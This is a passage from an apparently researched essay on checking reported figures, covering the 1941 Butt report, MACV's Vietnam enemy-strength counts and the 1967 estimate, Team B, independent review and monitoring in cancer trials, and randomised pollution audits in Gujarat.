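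Some of this was reasonable, but it had little effect on the decision. Cherwell told Churchill that "however inaccurate the figures may be", they were striking enough to show how badly navigation needed improving. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, thought the figures might be "wide of the mark" but agreed with Cherwell. Until then the air staff had worried mostly about aiming, and whether a bomb would miss by 300 yards or 1,000. Now they gave priority to getting the aircraft to the right place, through better training, operational research and radio aids. Gee, the first important radio aid, came into general use in the spring of 1942.

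It did not solve the problem immediately. *The Bomber War*, part of the Government of Canada's official history of the Canadian air force, records that photographs from raids on the Ruhr that April still rarely showed the target. Checking by photograph did become routine. After a later raid on Berlin, analysts plotted 468 photographs and found only five within three miles of the aiming point. Yet the same history reports considerable destruction in the city, so by then distance from the aiming point did not fully measure a raid's effects.

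Butt's figures showed that precise night bombing was failing, but not what should replace it. The air staff responded by choosing larger targets. In September 1941 its planners proposed to destroy 43 German towns, and used German raids on Coventry and other British towns to estimate the tonnage of bombs required. They assumed that only a quarter of the aircraft sent would reach the target, so they multiplied the tonnage by four and arrived at a force of 4,000 heavy bombers. Churchill drew the opposite lesson from the same fraction, telling Portal that if only a quarter of the bombs were hitting their targets, perfect accuracy would be worth as much as a fourfold increase in the force.

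### How American commanders measured progress in Vietnam

The war in South Vietnam had no steady front line whose movement could show who was winning, so the US military command in Saigon, known as MACV, relied heavily on numbers. One was the total enemy strength in the order of battle, a list of the enemy's forces and their size. In May 1967 that total was 292,000.

Part of that total was old guesswork. Harold Ford's declassified history, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, traces the figure for irregular forces (guerrillas and village militia) to a rough estimate that a visiting team of military analysts made in early 1962. One of the team, George Allen, later joined the CIA and called the figure a "guesstimate". In September 1967 MACV still listed 112,760 irregulars, the same number as a year and a half earlier, although both sides had been fighting and recruiting throughout. Ford was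 a CIA officer, and his history mostly favours the agency but also documents its mistakes.

MACV's second measure was the body count, the number of enemy soldiers that units reported killing. Westmoreland's staff hoped for a "crossover point" at which the enemy would lose people faster than it could replace them. Officers knew their superiors wanted high counts and often could not tell a dead guerrilla from a dead civilian. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed army generals who had held command in Vietnam, and 61% of those who answered said the counts were often inflated.

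The two measures also had to cover the same people. If units counted dead militiamen as enemy losses but the order of battle left out living ones, subtracting the losses from the order of battle would overstate how fast the enemy was shrinking, and a reader could not have detected the error from the totals.

The third measure was the Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967. Every month, American advisers in about 250 districts scored about 12,500 hamlets on 18 indicators of security and development. The hamlets received grades from A to E, with a separate category for those under Viet Cong control. Each adviser had an average of about 50 hamlets, too many to inspect closely each month, and depended on South Vietnamese officials for much of the information. Advisers were also supposed to help bring their districts under government control, so a poor grade reflected on their own work.

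At the end of 1967 the system showed about 67% of the population living in relatively secure places. The figure dropped to about 60% after the communist offensive of early 1968, so the grades responded to bad news, though this doesn't show that either figure was accurate. In 1970 the designers stopped asking advisers for overall judgements and asked them more factual questions instead. A computer combined the answers using a formula the advisers did not have. This made it harder for advisers to aim for a particular grade, but they still supplied the answers.

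### Adams's estimate

Sam Adams, a CIA analyst who started work on Vietnam in August 1965, compared the official figures for enemy strength with documents captured from the Viet Cong, the communist-led insurgents in the South. The CIA estimated 1,400 Communists in Phu Yen province, while the Viet Cong's own records listed 11,000, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of December 21*. On 22 August 1966 Adams circulated a memorandum arguing that American estimates were off by as many as 200,000 people. By December, after visiting Vietnam and reading many more reports, he put the enemy's total strength at 600,000.

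An obvious weakness of his method was that the captured papers covered only some places, which were not a random sample. Viet Cong officials may also have exaggerated their membership to please their superiors. Extrapolation could also give absurd results. If MACV had raised its national figure for irregulars in the same proportion as the Phu Yen figure, the new figure would have been nearly 900,000, far more than even Adams proposed.

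But others besides Adams also supported a higher figure. The CIA's Office of National Estimates, which did not accept his highest totals, judged in January 1967 that the number of irregulars had probably grown to between 250,000 and 300,000 during 1966. Replacing MACV's figure of 112,760 irregulars with that range raises its total to roughly 430,000 to 480,000. In May the CIA told the State Department that the total was probably around 500,000 and might be higher. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran MACV's order-of-battle section, privately told Allen in July that he agreed with the 500,000 estimate but had to keep the total under 300,000.

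Adams later presented himself as a lone dissenter, which Ford disputes. A memorandum declassified by the CIA (2004) lists his opportunities to argue his case, including a conference in Honolulu in February 1967 and the drafting of the joint estimate later that year. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had also come to doubt the military's reports. In April 1967 he took the unusual step of asking the CIA, a civilian agency, for its own regular assessments of enemy strength.

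### The bargaining over the 1967 estimate

Special National Intelligence Estimate 14.3-67 was supposed to settle the question of enemy strength in Vietnam. Such estimates give the agreed view of the American intelligence agencies, civilian and military. In June 1967, Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told the agencies to find an answer they could all accept. When they failed, he sent his Vietnam adviser, George Carver, to Saigon in September with a team that included Adams.

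Carver cabled home that MACV was "stonewalling, obviously under orders" and would accept no total above 300,000. Robert Komer, who ran the pacification programme under Westmoreland, opposed giving any number for irregulars because it would lead to "a politically unacceptable total over 400,000". Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, had warned in August that the command had been "projecting an image of success" for months and that newspapers would draw a gloomy conclusion from a higher figure.

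After three days of argument, Carver gave way. Several participants later said that Helms had ordered him to, but Carver said he had suggested the deal himself. Helms did not remember sending an order, and said in 1992 that it "didn't mean a damn" which figures the two sides agreed on. He had wanted the dispute over, and he was also fighting the military over whether American bombing was hampering the enemy's war effort.

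The agreement left the militia out of the total. By November the published figure had fallen again:

| Date | Source | Enemy strength in South Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| July 1966 | Joint intelligence estimate | 285,000 to 305,000 |
| December 1966 | Adams | 600,000 |
| May 1967 | MACV | 292,000 |
| May 1967 | CIA reply to the State Department | About 500,000, perhaps more |
| September 1967 | Saigon agreement | 249,000, plus 85,000 political organisers; militia not counted |
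| November 1967 | SNIE 14.3-67 | 188,000 to 208,000; political organisers and militia not counted |

The change in categories could have accounted for most of the apparent drop of nearly 100,000 between the two joint estimates. The drafters explained the change and wrote that the enemy's full military and political organisation was considerably larger, but they put this well below the conclusions, which gave the lower numbers. They also wrote that the enemy's strength was declining. A week after they finished, Westmoreland told the National Press Club in Washington that the enemy "sees the strength of his forces steadily declining".

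### What the Tet offensive showed

At the end of January 1968, during the Tet holiday, communist forces attacked 39 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals in two days, as well as Saigon and almost every allied airfield. The scale of the attack astonished the American public, which had heard for months that the enemy was weakening. At the end of March, President Johnson announced that he would not run for re-election.

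Tet discredited the official optimism, but it was a poor test of the competing totals for enemy strength. Estimates often put the force that began the offensive at around 80,000, which was possible even under the lowest official count. Carver argued afterwards that the enemy's failure to keep up the attack showed the agreed figures were "essentially in the right ball park". That failure was a poor test too, because a large militia of poorly armed part-timers might have been just as unable to sustain an offensive in the cities.

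The low figures may still have made the surprise worse. American intelligence agencies later reviewed their performance and concluded that the prevailing estimates of enemy losses and recruitment, along with reports of low morale, had "degraded our image of the enemy". In February Carver's own office told Helms that MACV's bookkeeping had a built-in bias towards underestimating what the enemy could do.

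The CIA doubted MACV's count, but its headquarters misjudged what the enemy would do next. Bob Layton, an analyst in the agency's Saigon office, led a small group that warned three times in November and December 1967 of a major offensive. On 8 December, the date of the group's most substantial paper, CIA headquarters issued a study in which all its analytical offices agreed that the enemy's strategy was to hang on. Carver sent Layton's paper to the White House but noted that it did not represent the agency's considered view.

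### Who counted as the enemy

Westmoreland sued the broadcaster CBS over a 1982 documentary that accused his command of conspiring to hide the enemy's true strength. Adams had worked on the programme as a consultant. The two sides settled in early 1985, before the jury could decide. Edwin Moïse, a historian of the Tet offensive, notes that the trial led to the release of a huge amount of information about American intelligence and the communist forces. In *Oral History Transcript*, Adams (1984) asked who in the South "do you count as enemies", and the trial has not ended the argument over whom the analysts should have counted.

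MACV's officers had real reasons for leaving out the militia. Its members were part-timers who were hard to classify and even harder to count, and many had few weapons or none. Adding them to the trained battalions would have produced a large total that didn't measure how much fighting the enemy could do. R. Jack Smith, the CIA's head of analysis, thought the evidence for the higher total was "spongy" and that insisting on it would have been intellectually dishonest.

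However, Carver himself wrote after the Saigon agreement that the Viet Cong used irregulars heavily and quite often gave them combat tasks. Irregulars could also lay mines, carry supplies and keep watch. The CIA's Saigon office pointed out that uniformed full-time troops did much of this work in the American and South Vietnamese forces. Leaving out Viet Cong helpers while counting allied soldiers who did similar jobs would make the allied advantage look larger.

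Either definition could have been useful if everyone had applied it consistently. But MACV had included irregulars in its total for years, and insisted on removing them only when new evidence would have raised their number. Hawkins and his superior, General Joseph McChristian, testified at the trial that they had known the ceiling of 300,000 was artificial. Their testimony is stronger evidence of political pressure than anything in Adams's documents. It doesn't make his estimate of 600,000 correct, because the true number could have been well above 300,000 and still below 600,000.

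### Team B: new people, old evidence

In 1976 American officials brought in outsiders to correct another set of intelligence estimates. Members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel from outside the agencies, believed that the official estimates understated the Soviet nuclear threat. They had some grounds, since estimates in the 1960s had forecast too few Soviet long-range missiles. George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, agreed to let groups of outside experts, known as Team B, examine the evidence behind the official estimates and write their own. The CIA's analysts and their colleagues became Team A.

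Team B had separate panels on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on objectives, which became by far the best known. The panel's report, since declassified, says that the organisers deliberately picked people known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. One of them was Daniel Graham, a retired general who had been MACV's chief of estimates in 1967 and had defended the low count of enemy forces. According to Allen, Graham later admitted that he had not believed the count but defended it because it was the command's position.

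The panel concluded that the official estimates understated the Soviet threat, but several of its own estimates proved much too high. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was about 235. The panel also looked for signs that the Soviet navy could detect submarines by means other than sound. It found no evidence of a working system, but suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one without the Americans noticing, so the lack of evidence could not count against the threat.

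Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst who reviewed the declassified records in 2003, judged that virtually all of the panel's criticisms of the official estimate had proved wrong. Pipes defended the exercise, arguing that the CIA's analysts had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did, and had paid too little attention to Soviet military writing. Outsiders can usefully make such criticisms because they concern how analysts reason from evidence that both groups can read. But outsiders could not supply missing facts about how many bombers Soviet factories would build.

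Team B's members were independent, but they used the same intelligence files as the other team, so any gap or mistake in those files affected both. The teams reached different conclusions largely because they interpreted the files differently, and the organisers had chosen the outsiders for their interpretation. Anyone who knew the membership could have guessed which way the panel would revise the estimate. Bush might have learned more by adding a panel known for taking a milder view, since he could then have seen how much the estimate could vary in each direction on the same evidence.

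Butt was also an outsider, but he had photographs, which showed where an aircraft had been regardless of what its crew believed. Adams used records the enemy had made for its own purposes. Both sources had different faults from the official figures, so they could reveal errors that re-reading the official reports would not have revealed.

Independent data can still be wasted if the people who hold it cannot or will not act on it. Coningham had photographs in December 1940 but regained his old confidence within a month. Hawkins had evidence for a higher count but had orders not to use it. Butt, by contrast, reported to Cherwell, who could take the results straight to the prime minister.

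Team A's estimates were also too high. In 1989 the CIA compared its past forecasts of Soviet long-range nuclear forces with what the Soviet Union had built, and found that its forecasts from 1974 to 1986 had generally overestimated the pace of modernisation. An official who averaged the two teams' estimates in 1976 would have been further from the truth than one who relied on Team A alone.

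## Clinical trials: re-reading scans and checking hospital records

Butt had photographs only from crews that carried cameras, and Adams had documents only from places where somebody had captured them. People who oversee drug trials usually have better material, because hospitals keep the original scans and files, and an outsider can recheck any of them. Trials also compare two groups of patients, so an error that affects both groups equally does much less harm than it would in a survey. Researchers have measured the effects of rereading cancer patients' scans and of visiting hospitals to compare a trial's database with the patients' files.

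### How a doctor's reading can favour a drug

Many cancer trials measure progression-free survival, the time from when a patient enters the trial until the cancer progresses or the patient dies. This gives an answer sooner than waiting for deaths, but someone has to decide when the cancer has progressed. Stone, Macpherson and colleagues (2015) explain the usual criteria in *Model free audit methodology for bias evaluation of tumour progression in oncology*. A doctor chooses several tumours at the start and adds up their longest diameters on each later scan. The cancer has progressed if the total rises 20% above its lowest value, other tumours clearly grow, or a new one appears. Two competent doctors may choose different tumours, measure the same one differently or disagree about whether a faint spot is new.

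In an open-label trial, the doctor also knows which treatment the patient is getting. *Blinded Independent Central Review of PFS Endpoint* (Amit, Bushnell and colleagues, 2009) describes two ways this could favour a new drug. A doctor who thinks a patient in the control group is doing badly may record progression because of symptoms, without evidence from a scan. A doctor who thinks a patient on the new drug is doing well may continue the treatment even though the scan meets the criteria for progression. Both doctors may be honest and acting in the patient's interest. A blinded trial hides the treatment from doctors, but many cancer drugs have side effects that reveal it.

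Regulators therefore often ask for blinded independent central review. The hospitals send their scans to an outside firm, whose radiologists read them without knowing who received which treatment. Statisticians then recalculate the drug's effect from the dates on which these radiologists judged that the disease had progressed. Stone and colleagues put the cost for a large trial at as much as $4–5 million. The drug's developer normally pays, so the radiologists are independent of the treating doctors but not entirely of the company.

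### Frequent disagreement about patients, close agreement about drugs

*Blinded Independent Central Review of PFS Endpoints* (Sargent, 2009) introduced a conference panel on when trials need central review. At the panel, Lori Dodd, a statistician at the US National Institutes of Health, presented results from E2100, a trial of the drug bevacizumab in advanced breast cancer. Among the 649 patients whose scans were available, local doctors and central reviewers disagreed about progression in 36% of cases, even though dates within six weeks of each other counted as agreement. But two central reviewers also disagreed in 34% of cases. They didn't know which treatment each patient had received, so that knowledge can't explain their disagreement, and most of the disagreement between local doctors and central reviewers probably came from the difficulty of reading the scans.

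The estimates of the drug's effect were much closer. Trials usually express this effect as a hazard ratio, the rate of disease progression or death among patients on the new treatment divided by the rate in the control group. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a lower ratio favours the drug. The hazard ratio was 0.42 using the local readings and 0.48 using the central readings, each with a margin of error of about 0.1.

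Central review could confirm that bevacizumab had delayed progression in E2100, but not whether the delay was worthwhile for patients. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its approval of the drug for breast cancer because later trials had found a smaller delay and no evidence that patients lived longer.

Other trials show a similar pattern. Dodd, in *Use of blinded independent central review of PFS in definitive trials*, says that local and central readers typically disagree about more than 30% of patients. Yet she reports a correlation of 0.95 between local and central hazard ratios across 27 large randomised trials pooled by a drug industry group, and 0.91 in another set of 33. FDA staff who pooled trials from the agency's own files also concluded that rereading every scan might be unnecessary. Some trials appear in more than one of these analyses.

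A high correlation doesn't rule out bias. If doctors made every drug look exactly 10% better than it was, the correlation would still be perfect. The average ratio of central to local results is more informative. *Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials* (Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues, 2023) calculated it for every randomised trial that the drug company Roche supported between 2006 and 2020 and that had both kinds of reading. The central hazard ratio was 4.4% higher on average, so the local doctors made the drugs look slightly better. The gap was 6.2% in open-label comparisons and 1.4% in double-blind ones, in which neither patients nor doctors are told the treatment.

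Despite those averages, some comparisons showed large differences. In 37% of the open-label comparisons, the central hazard ratio was more than 15% higher than the local one, compared with 18% of the double-blind comparisons. Trials with gaps this large tended to be smaller.

The two readings still agreed on statistical significance in 40 of the 46 comparisons where the trial had planned a formal test. In five of the other six, the drug's benefit was significant on the local readings but not on the central ones. Regulators approved two of those five drugs anyway, and Roche did not apply for approval based on the other three trials. Lian and colleagues conclude that central review rarely affected decisions. They worked for Roche or its subsidiary Genentech, which would save money if regulators asked for fewer reviews. However, they included every eligible trial, which made it harder to select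 favourable ones.

Selective publication is a bigger problem for analyses of published trials. According to *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs*, only about half of the reports that mentioned both kinds of reading gave both results. If companies tend to leave out the less flattering result when the two disagree, the published results will overstate how closely the readings agree.

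Most of the doctors in the Roche trials also worked under protocols that included central review. Lian and colleagues point out that knowing somebody else would read the scans may have made the doctors more careful. The close agreement therefore shows that they were fairly accurate when they expected a check, but not how accurate they would be if regulators abolished the checks.

### Why equal errors cancel

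Suppose that tumours shrink in 40% of patients on a new drug and 30% of patients on the old one, a difference of 10 percentage points. Suppose also that doctors mistakenly record shrinkage in a tenth of the patients who had none, whichever drug they were taking. The recorded rates are then 46% and 37%. Both are too high, but the difference between them is 9 points, close to the true 10. If doctors make the same mistake only with patients on the new drug, the recorded rates are 46% and 30%, and the difference grows to 16 points.

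In general, let p be the true response rate in a group, a the share of non-responders whom doctors wrongly record as responders, and m the share of true responders whom they miss. The recorded rate is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − m).

If a and m are the same in both groups, the first term disappears when one rate is subtracted from the other, leaving

recorded difference = (1 − a − m) × true difference.

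Equal errors therefore shrink the difference, as long as a and m add up to less than 1, so they can hide the benefit of a good drug but don't, on average, make a useless one look effective. The FDA likewise wrote in its response to Amit and colleagues that random measurement errors make false positive conclusions less likely.

*Concordance in assessments between investigators and blinded independent central review* (Tang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 comparisons of response rates from blood cancer trials, nearly all of them open-label. Local doctors put the odds of a response (responders divided by non-responders) 23% higher than central reviewers did in the experimental groups and 30% higher in the control groups. But the local estimate of the drugs' benefit was only 1% lower than the central one, well within the margin of error.

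Errors cancel this way only when a trial has a control group. *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates* reviewed cancer trials without one, and its title gives the main finding. Tang and colleagues, however, found almost no gap between local and central response rates in 29 blood cancer trials without a control group. Still, an overseer who needs the rate itself, rather than a comparison, can't count on errors cancelling. Someone comparing two AI models scored by the same automated grader can count on it only if the grader makes the same mistakes equally often with both.

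This also explains why the overall level of disagreement is a poor test of bias. In the trials that Sargent's panel discussed, it had little connection with the gap between local and central hazard ratios. That gap was much more closely related to how the disagreements differed between the treatment groups, with a correlation of −0.68 across 12 trials. A trial may give a fair estimate of the drug's effect even if readers disagree about 40% of patients in each group, but there is reason to suspect bias if they disagree about 10% in one group and 25% in the other.

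### When the scans stop too early

Central review has its own bias. When a local doctor sees progression on a patient's week-12 scan and ends the treatment, the patient normally stops getting the trial's scheduled scans. If the central reviewer sees no progression on the same scan, nobody can tell when the reviewer would have seen it. Statisticians then "censor" the patient, counting them as free of progression up to week 12 and leaving them out afterwards.

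This method assumes that censored patients would have done about as well as those who remained. But a patient whose doctor has just seen signs of growth is likely to get worse soon. If doctors call progression early mainly in the control group, the central analysis loses control patients who were about to progress, which makes the control group look healthier than it was. The central result would then underestimate the drug's benefit while the local result overestimated it, and the true benefit would lie between the two.

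Many patients can be affected. Stone and colleagues describe a colorectal cancer trial with 1,422 patients in which local doctors recorded 924 progressions and central reviewers recorded 754. Recording fewer progressions also makes a trial less able to detect a real effect. Some of the Roche drugs that passed locally and failed centrally may have failed for this reason, not because the doctors were biased.

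Reading scans centrally as they arrive, before the local doctor ends the treatment, would reduce the problem, but Lian and colleagues say this faces practical, ethical and legal obstacles. Central reviewers may also know less than the doctor, who has examined the patient and heard about new symptoms. So when the two readings differ, at least one is wrong, but it isn't always clear which.

### Re-reading a random sample

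If local and central readings usually lead to the same conclusion about a drug, re-reading every scan may waste money. Dodd and other statisticians published a method in 2011 for starting with a sample. As Stone and colleagues and the 2009 conference papers describe it, the procedure has five steps:

1. The local readings must first show an effect that is statistically significant and large enough to matter to patients. If they don't, the drug has failed and there is no need for an audit.
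2. Statisticians choose patients at random, and central reviewers read all the scans of those patients.
3. The statisticians estimate the hazard ratio that a central review of every patient would have given. They combine the central readings of the sample with the local readings of the whole trial, which makes the estimate more precise than the sample alone would allow.
4. They calculate a confidence interval for that ratio and compare its upper end with a threshold. The threshold can be 1, which means no benefit, or a lower figure that represents the smallest worthwhile benefit. If the upper end is below the threshold, the audit has confirmed the result.
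5. If it isn't, central reviewers read everybody's scans and the statisticians test the drug again. Because the drug gets two chances to pass, each test has to be stricter than a single one would be.

The last two steps put the burden of proof on the company. An inconclusive sample leads to a full review, and the company can't treat a lack of evidence of bias as evidence that the local readings were sound.

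E2100 already had a complete central review, so Dodd's group could test the method by drawing 1,000 random samples from it. The results depended on how much the audit had to prove:

| What the audit had to confirm | Success with 20% of patients | Success with 50% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| The drug delayed progression at all | 89% | 100% |
| The delay was at least one month | 74% | 99.9% |
| The delay was at least two months | 50% | 91% |

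Bevacizumab's effect in E2100 was unusually large, which made it easy to confirm. *An audit strategy for time-to-event outcomes measured with error* (Dodd, Korn and colleagues, 2013) applied the method to five trials. In one with a large effect (722 people, hazard ratio 0.48), reviewers had to read an average of 28% of the data, and the audit always confirmed the local result. In the trials with weaker effects or fewer patients, they had to read between 57% and 100%. When a drug's effect is small, even a full central review may fail to confirm it, because differences between readers add noise. The sample audit therefore saves the most reading in trials where an error by the local doctors was least likely to change the trial's conclusion.

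A rival method from the drug industry group tests for bias directly. It measures whether local doctors called progression earlier than central reviewers more often in the control group, or later more often in the experimental group. In simulations with about 80 progressions and a 10-point difference as the threshold for flagging bias, it detected bias a little over 80% of the time and cleared unbiased trials at a similar rate. But when FDA staff compared the two methods on 26 completed trials, the industry method repeatedly missed bias in a trial of carcinoid tumours, according to Dodd.

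Stone and colleagues proposed a third method, which compares the local and central hazard ratios within the sample. Their calculations for a trial of 500 patients show that an overseer who makes a small audit sensitive to bias must accept many false alarms. They required a 90% chance of ordering a full review if the central hazard ratio for the whole trial was 25% higher than the local one. With 300 patients in the sample, a trial in which the two ratios were equal would avoid a full review 96% of the time. This fell to 76% with 200 patients and 47% with 100.

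In July 2012 the FDA's cancer drug advisers discussed these ideas. All of them thought the agency should consider sample audits, but they didn't recommend a particular method. They advised against ending central review and wanted companies to face what Dodd's slides call the "threat" of a full review. Citeline's *ODAC Backs Random Sample Audits Of Progression Events* reports that they also wanted the FDA to be free to require a full review for some tumour types and trial sizes.

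Sample audits were still uncommon in 2023. Lian and colleagues attribute this to the need for large samples, possible delays, the choice between competing methods and the uncertainty of the results. The savings are also limited, because a company still has to collect and store every scan in case the sample triggers a full review. Stone and colleagues estimate that reading scans accounts for only half the cost of central review, so a company that re-reads the scans of half its patients saves about a quarter of that cost, or $1 million to $1.25 million.

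### Three ways to check a hospital's records

Central review tests a doctor's judgement. A trial can also go wrong because a nurse types in the wrong date, a hospital enrols someone who doesn't qualify, or a researcher invents patients. Trial organisers send staff called monitors to look for such problems. Traditionally, the monitors compared every entry in the trial's database with the hospital's files, a process called source data verification.

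Risk-based monitoring concentrates on errors that could harm patients or change the result. In *Hand-suture versus stapling for closure of loop ileostomy*, a bowel surgery trial, half of the hospitals were monitored this way. Under the trial's plan, monitors were to check patients' consent, eligibility, treatment, main outcomes and serious adverse events, and to skip less important entries.

Central monitoring searches the whole database for odd patterns without anyone visiting the hospitals. A hospital may report no adverse events when others report many, or its measurements may vary too little from patient to patient. Of 200 blood pressures read by machine, about 20 should end in zero. If 60 do at one hospital, chance is a very unlikely explanation, but the figures could be invented or a nurse could be rounding them by hand, and someone still has to visit to find out. The method also works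 mainly by comparing hospitals, so it tends to miss a mistake that all of them make.

### What the visits found

The German study ADAMON randomly assigned 213 hospital sites in 11 academic trials to either extensive or risk-based monitoring visits (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017, *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*). The extensively monitored sites had about twice as many visits and 2.7 times as much of the monitors' time. Independent auditors later examined the files of 1,618 patients and found at least one major problem in 996 (62%).

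The auditors found major problems about equally often under both approaches. Given the margin of error, extensive visiting could have reduced the share of patients with a major problem by at most 8 percentage points. That share varied far more between trials, from 18% to 99% of audited patients. Brosteanu and colleagues suspect that complicated or badly justified rules in some trials caused many of the violations. Simpler rules might prevent such violations, which more visits would do little to reduce.

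TEMPER, a British study run in three cancer trials from 2013 to 2016, tested whether central data could show which hospitals most needed a visit. *Monitoring metrics over time* explains that each trial chose its own warning signs and thresholds. Software then identified the hospitals that crossed many of those thresholds. In *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, Stenning, Cragg and colleagues paired each of 42 flagged hospitals with a similar one that had few warnings, and monitors visited both.

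The monitors found a new major or critical problem at 88% of the flagged hospitals and 81% of the others, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Many of the problems involved renewing patients' consent after the trial's information changed. Excluding these, the figures were 86% and 60%, so the warnings had some value. But a monitor who visited only flagged hospitals would have missed serious problems at most of the rest. The warning signs came from the central database, which could not show whether a patient had signed the right version of the paper consent form kept at the hospital.

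The organisers of START, an international trial of when to begin HIV treatment, tested whether on-site monitoring visits were worth making. They randomly assigned some sites to have regular visits and others to have none. All sites had central and local checks. Wyman Engen and Huppler Hullsiek (2020), in *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial*, report that more violations of the eligibility and consent rules were found at sites with visits, as were more clinical events that hospitals had reported over six months late. The monitors found no fraud or altered data. The visits cost more than $2 million, and Wyman Engen and Huppler Hullsiek judged that they were of limited value to the trial.

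That judgement is about this one trial, whose sites also had other checks. Finding no fraud doesn't show that monitoring is useless against it, since fraud is rare and the prospect of a visit may discourage it. *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings*, a later analysis of TEMPER, lists training and good relations with hospital staff among the benefits of visits, although it describes the value of source data verification as limited.

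Checking every entry also corrects very few of them. TransCelerate, a group of drug companies, published an analysis of 1,168 trials in 2014. Hospitals had changed about 3.7% of the data after first entering it, and source data verification accounted for changes to only about 1.1%. TransCelerate's members pay for this checking and had an interest in doing less of it. The percentage would also count a corrected date of death the same as a corrected telephone number. Even so, the analysis supports checking the important entries carefully instead of checking everything.

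Most of the remaining mistakes in a large randomised trial should also affect both treatment groups about equally, so they are more likely to obscure a drug's effect than to create a false one. A violation can still be serious without affecting the result, as when a patient never gave proper consent, so an auditor needs to say whether a finding represents harm to patients or to the reliability of the result.

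The international rules now reflect this evidence. The International Council for Harmonisation, in which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, adopted a revised guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), in January 2025. The European Union began applying it that July, and the FDA published it in September. The previous version, from 2016, already allowed risk-based and central monitoring. Under the new one, organisers should decide at the design stage which data and procedures matter most, and match their checks to the risks. Monitors may compare samples of data with the hospital's files, and may need to change the sample size if earlier checks reveal problems.

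### Outsiders who see the results first

Large trials often have a data monitoring committee, a small group of independent doctors and statisticians who review the results while the trial is running. The committee can see how each treatment group is doing, but the company and the doctors running the trial normally can't. If they saw promising early results, the company might change the trial to protect those results, and the doctors might stop enrolling patients in the other group.

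*Triggered Escalating Real-Time Adherence Intervention to Promote Rapid HIV Viral Suppression*, the plan for an American study of young people with HIV, divides oversight between the research team and an independent committee. The research team holds monthly calls about enrolment and data quality, using figures that combine the treatment groups. The independent committee reviews safety at planned points and can recommend that the team continue, change or stop the study.

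Such committees can have a large effect. In a trial in Uganda and Zimbabwe, 813 adults with HIV either continued their treatment or took repeated 12-week breaks from it. *CD8+ T-Cell Responses before and after Structured Treatment Interruption in Ugandan Adults*, a study of some of the participants, reports that the trial stopped early after its committee reviewed the data.

Frequent reviews make false findings more likely. If a committee looks at the results five times, at equal intervals, and stops as soon as a difference reaches the usual 5% significance level, a drug with no effect has about a 14% chance of appearing to work or to do harm. Committees therefore usually demand much stronger evidence at early reviews. They also depend on the hospitals' data, so their independence helps them interpret the figures impartially but doesn't protect them from errors in the records.

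## Pollution audits in Gujarat: who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. To test whether these payments influenced the auditors, four economists changed the terms for some of them, including who paid them, and compared the results. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that auditors working under the new terms were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as a legal one, and that the plants they audited then polluted less.

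### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered the plants most likely to pollute to submit a yearly audit, because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each plant hired a certified audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took air and water samples, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

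The court had included several safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports, and it could close a plant that exceeded pollution limits.

Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Proper measurements at a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but plants that disclosed what they paid had paid 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the samples. The regulator gave the reports only a cursory review because it considered them useless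 for enforcement. Industry groups then went to court, arguing that the audits should be scrapped because the regulator ignored them, but they lost.

Auditors had two reasons to report low readings. A plant that disliked its report could hire someone else the next year, so a reputation for leniency brought in business. An auditor who agreed on the results in advance could also skip the sampling and laboratory work and charge less than an honest competitor. The same economists found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but this advantage was evidently too weak to prevent false reporting.

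### Four changes at half the plants

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly picked 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. For the audits of 2009 and 2010, the new system made four changes:

- Random assignment: the researchers assigned each plant an auditor, whom it had to accept.
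- A fixed fee: auditors received 45,000 rupees per plant from a common pool, whatever they reported. The researchers had raised the money for the study.
- Random re-checks: staff from engineering colleges measured 20% of the auditors' readings again, typically about ten days after the audit visit. Auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced the visits.
- Pay for accuracy, in the second year only: the half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

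The accuracy score was the average difference between an auditor's readings and the re-checks across nine measures of air and water pollution. Averaging tended to cancel out chance differences in either direction, but not steady under-reporting.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare each auditor's reading with a second measurement of the same pollutant at the same place.

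### Readings just below the limit

| Share of readings at the end of the second year | Auditors | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system: particulates above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old system: particulates at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| New system: particulates at 75–100% of the limit | 39% | 14% |
| Old system: all pollutants, within the limit | 85% | 56% |
| New system: all pollutants, within the limit | 67% | 62% |

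(Particulates are the dust and soot in boiler smoke. The last two rows come from adding up estimates in the paper, so they are approximate.)

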